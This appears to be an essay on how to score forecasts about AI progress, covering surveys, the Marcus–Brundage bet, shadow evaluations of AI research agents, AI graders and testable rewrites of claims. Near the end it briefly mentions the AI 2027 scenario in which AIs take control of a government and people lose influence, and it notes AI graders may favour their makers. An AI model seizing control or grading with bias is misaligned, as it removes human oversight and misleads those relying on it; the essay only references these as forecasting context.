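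| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast benchmarks well, except for Cybench, but predicted only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. The survey contributed to the revenue error by using an old OpenAI figure in its starting value, which should have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion.

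The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped that category. This can happen to any question that relies on a company's own ratings, so the question writer should name a backup source.

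In the survey, respondents who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 forecast the year's outcomes about as accurately as those who expected this to happen later. A grader therefore could not use the accuracy of these forecasts to distinguish the two camps. People who disagree completely about what next year's test scores mean can still make similar predictions of the scores.

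The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd, a panel member, describes several questions on which the panel expected slower progress than occurred. Most members expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

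A survey's accuracy depends heavily on who answers it. The AI Digest's respondents, most of whom expected very fast progress, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Todd was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, yet in August 2025 he forecast a score of only 32% for the end of 2026. AI passed that within months and reached 94% by September 2026. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86.

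LEAP also uses a scale of technological impact, which can cover changes that no benchmark measures. But somebody will eventually have to decide where AI falls on the scale, and the two camps may disagree about that even when they have the same facts.

### Public bets

A bet forces two opponents to agree on a test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, describes a bet about ten tasks for AI between Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

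At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of success (20,000/22,000). Marcus should accept if he thinks the chance is any lower, so his acceptance shows only that he puts it below 91%. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Early on, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

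The bet's terms are unusually careful. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will ask whether a task was feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody had tried it. The suggested cost is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. After publishing the bet, Marcus and Brundage publicly clarified two tasks. One, converting proofs into a form that a computer can check, had covered any proof in the literature, and they narrowed it to 20 papers that rely mostly on results already in the computer libraries.

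The remaining weakness is in three of the tasks, which require a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. AI can't reach eight without completing at least one of them, because there are only seven other tasks. The result may therefore depend on whether the judges consider a screenplay good enough.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks that AI had solved by September 2026 at "approximately zero". This is one bettor's estimate, and it looks too low, because AI agents were already producing computer-checked proofs of new theorems, which suggests that converting existing proofs was at least possible. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. If the judges ruled every year, outsiders could score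 such claims without relying on either bettor.

### Tests designed by both camps

Forecasters can state in advance what would change their own beliefs, as Edison did for the grades of *Situational Awareness*, and simple arithmetic will show whether they are being consistent. Suppose a sceptic gives strong AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. He says he would raise this to 20% if an AI wrote a publishable research paper by the end of 2027, and he thinks that is 20% likely. He then has to lower his estimate to 1.25% if no such paper appears, because

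0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%.

A sceptic who would move up after a success but would not move down after a failure is being inconsistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt by people who disagreed about AI risk to design a test together. The 22 participants included a concerned group, who put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, who put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

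In their joint statement of November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues said they were working on metrics that would show in advance whether the world was heading for *AI 2027* or for AI as a normal technology. The statement contains no such metric, but a footnote comes close by recording a disagreement with dates attached. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to stop failing at simple chores, such as booking a flight, "plausibly within five years, probably within 10 years", while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. The two sides could agree to have an AI book 1,000 flights on ordinary websites in November 2035 and compare its rate of serious mistakes with that of human travel agents.

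The two camps also disagree about how well benchmark scores show whether AI can automate AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two finished papers that were not yet public, so an AI could not look up the findings. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write its own paper on each question. Scientists who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

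They firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never changed course. Both spent less than half of the $3,000. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and one reviewer belonged to the core research team. The test also left out Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate and that this could have influenced their work. They recruited collaborators with other views, published the reviews, and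 want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team next time. The AI Futures Project could then choose half of the papers and reviewers, and both sides could publish their probabilities before the agents start.

### AI systems as graders

AI graders are cheap and can read far more than most experts. Harris used Claude to grade *Situational Awareness*, and Cotra delegated much of her August review to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The two models disagreed about whether an AI had organized a birthday party: Fable thought one probably had without anybody reporting it, and Sol thought none had. Fable also decided at first that AI had managed the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. A grader using AI should therefore ask for the specific example behind each verdict.

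The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues compared those reviews with the experts'. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance, but they were too lenient about how much the faults mattered. Their usual verdict was "Weak Reject", for papers that the experts thought were nowhere near good enough.

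There is also some evidence on consistency, but it comes from forecasting, not grading. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,417 questions about past events and a fixed library of documents for the AI to search. They ran the same agent eight times on 200 especially difficult questions. On 38% of them, some runs gave a probability above 50% and others gave a probability below 50%. An AI asked only once to grade a borderline forecast may give an equally arbitrary verdict.

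Running an AI grader several times helps only with random errors. If each run is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine runs will be right 90% of the time. But on 45% of the difficult questions, all eight runs gave probabilities on the wrong side of 50%, so a majority vote would have changed nothing. Some of those outcomes may simply have been surprising. Still, repeated runs of one model will share whatever bias that model has, including any bias toward the company that made it. Grading should therefore use models from several companies and have people settle the disagreements.

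AI may be more useful for helping opponents write the test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), an AI tool helped two groups of researchers state their claims formally and served as an impartial observer. The groups' levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. The study did not compare this with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so the AI may not have caused the change.

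### Two vague claims, rewritten

The AI Futures Project opens *AI 2027* by predicting that superhuman AI will have an "enormous" impact within ten years, greater than the Industrial Revolution's. Ren and Khoja have published a similar question, giving a 75% chance that world GDP will double within some four-year period before the end of 2040. But doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, far more than the Industrial Revolution produced, and 2040 is too late to test a claim about the next decade.

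Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations will be slow to use AI where mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project takes them to mean that adoption in these settings could take decades even after advanced AI exists. A fair test should therefore start only once an AI can do the work. For legal work, it could start when an AI completes one of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. Ren and Khoja give AI an 85% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

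| | AGI-race claim | Normal-technology claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | World GDP, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 10% in each of two consecutive years | Lawyers still write most of the text in at least half of the briefs filed in US federal appeals courts |
| Date | The second year is 2034 or earlier | Briefs filed in 2032 |
| Source | The International Monetary Fund's figures, as published in October 2035 | An anonymous survey of the lawyers behind 1,000 randomly chosen briefs |
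| Judge | Three economists, one chosen by each camp and the third by the other two | Three retired judges, chosen in the same way |
| Condition | The United States and China have not jointly capped computing power for AI for more than a year in total | The judges of the bet rule that AI could write such briefs by the end of 2027 |

Both camps should give a probability for each event and each condition. The growth question requires two consecutive years because a single year of fast growth could reflect recovery from a war or pandemic.

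The growth question leaves out much of what the AI Futures Project meant by "impact". GDP would not show that AIs had taken control of a government, or that people had lost influence over the future. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the question could not be scored because nobody would be alive to publish GDP figures. Growth could also reach 10% for reasons unrelated to AI, though that is unlikely for the whole world.

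The question about briefs replaces "decades" with five years, and the whole economy with a small part of one profession. It also measures who writes the text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor care more about who makes the decisions. Lawyers might let AI write every word but still choose the arguments themselves. The rewritten claim would then be false, even though the original might still be true.

### The objection that measurable questions miss the point

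Losses like these are the main objection to all of these methods, and with AI they may also bias the results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a company to train its models on. A forecaster who looks for clear questions will therefore tend to choose the ones where AI improves fastest. Cotra admits this about her own ten tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. She found AI reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but partly for this reason, she did not think she should automatically raise her estimates for more extreme milestones.

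Clear questions can also make AI look worse than it is, because an agent may fail a test when it hits a CAPTCHA or some other obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. Kapoor, Kirgis and their co-authors therefore recommend adding a few long, realistic tasks where people may help the agent past such obstacles and then study its actions in detail. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. Such trials show what AI can do at its best, but they are hard to repeat, and a single success doesn't show how often an agent would succeed.

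Financial questions have the same problem. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), found it hard to define a crash. They settled on low revenue at three companies, with conditions such as Anthropic earning less than $400 million in 2025 or 2026. Anyone can check these conditions, but AI companies' share prices could collapse while their revenue kept growing, and most people would call that a crash.

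Even so, refusing to ask measurable questions would be worse. The AI Digest's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone and still underestimated revenue by half, which they learned only because they had written down a number. Forecasters who worry about losing a claim's meaning can also ask whether a named panel will judge the original sentence broadly right. If growth stayed below 10% and the panel still ruled that AI had mattered more than the Industrial Revolution, readers would know that GDP had been the wrong measure.
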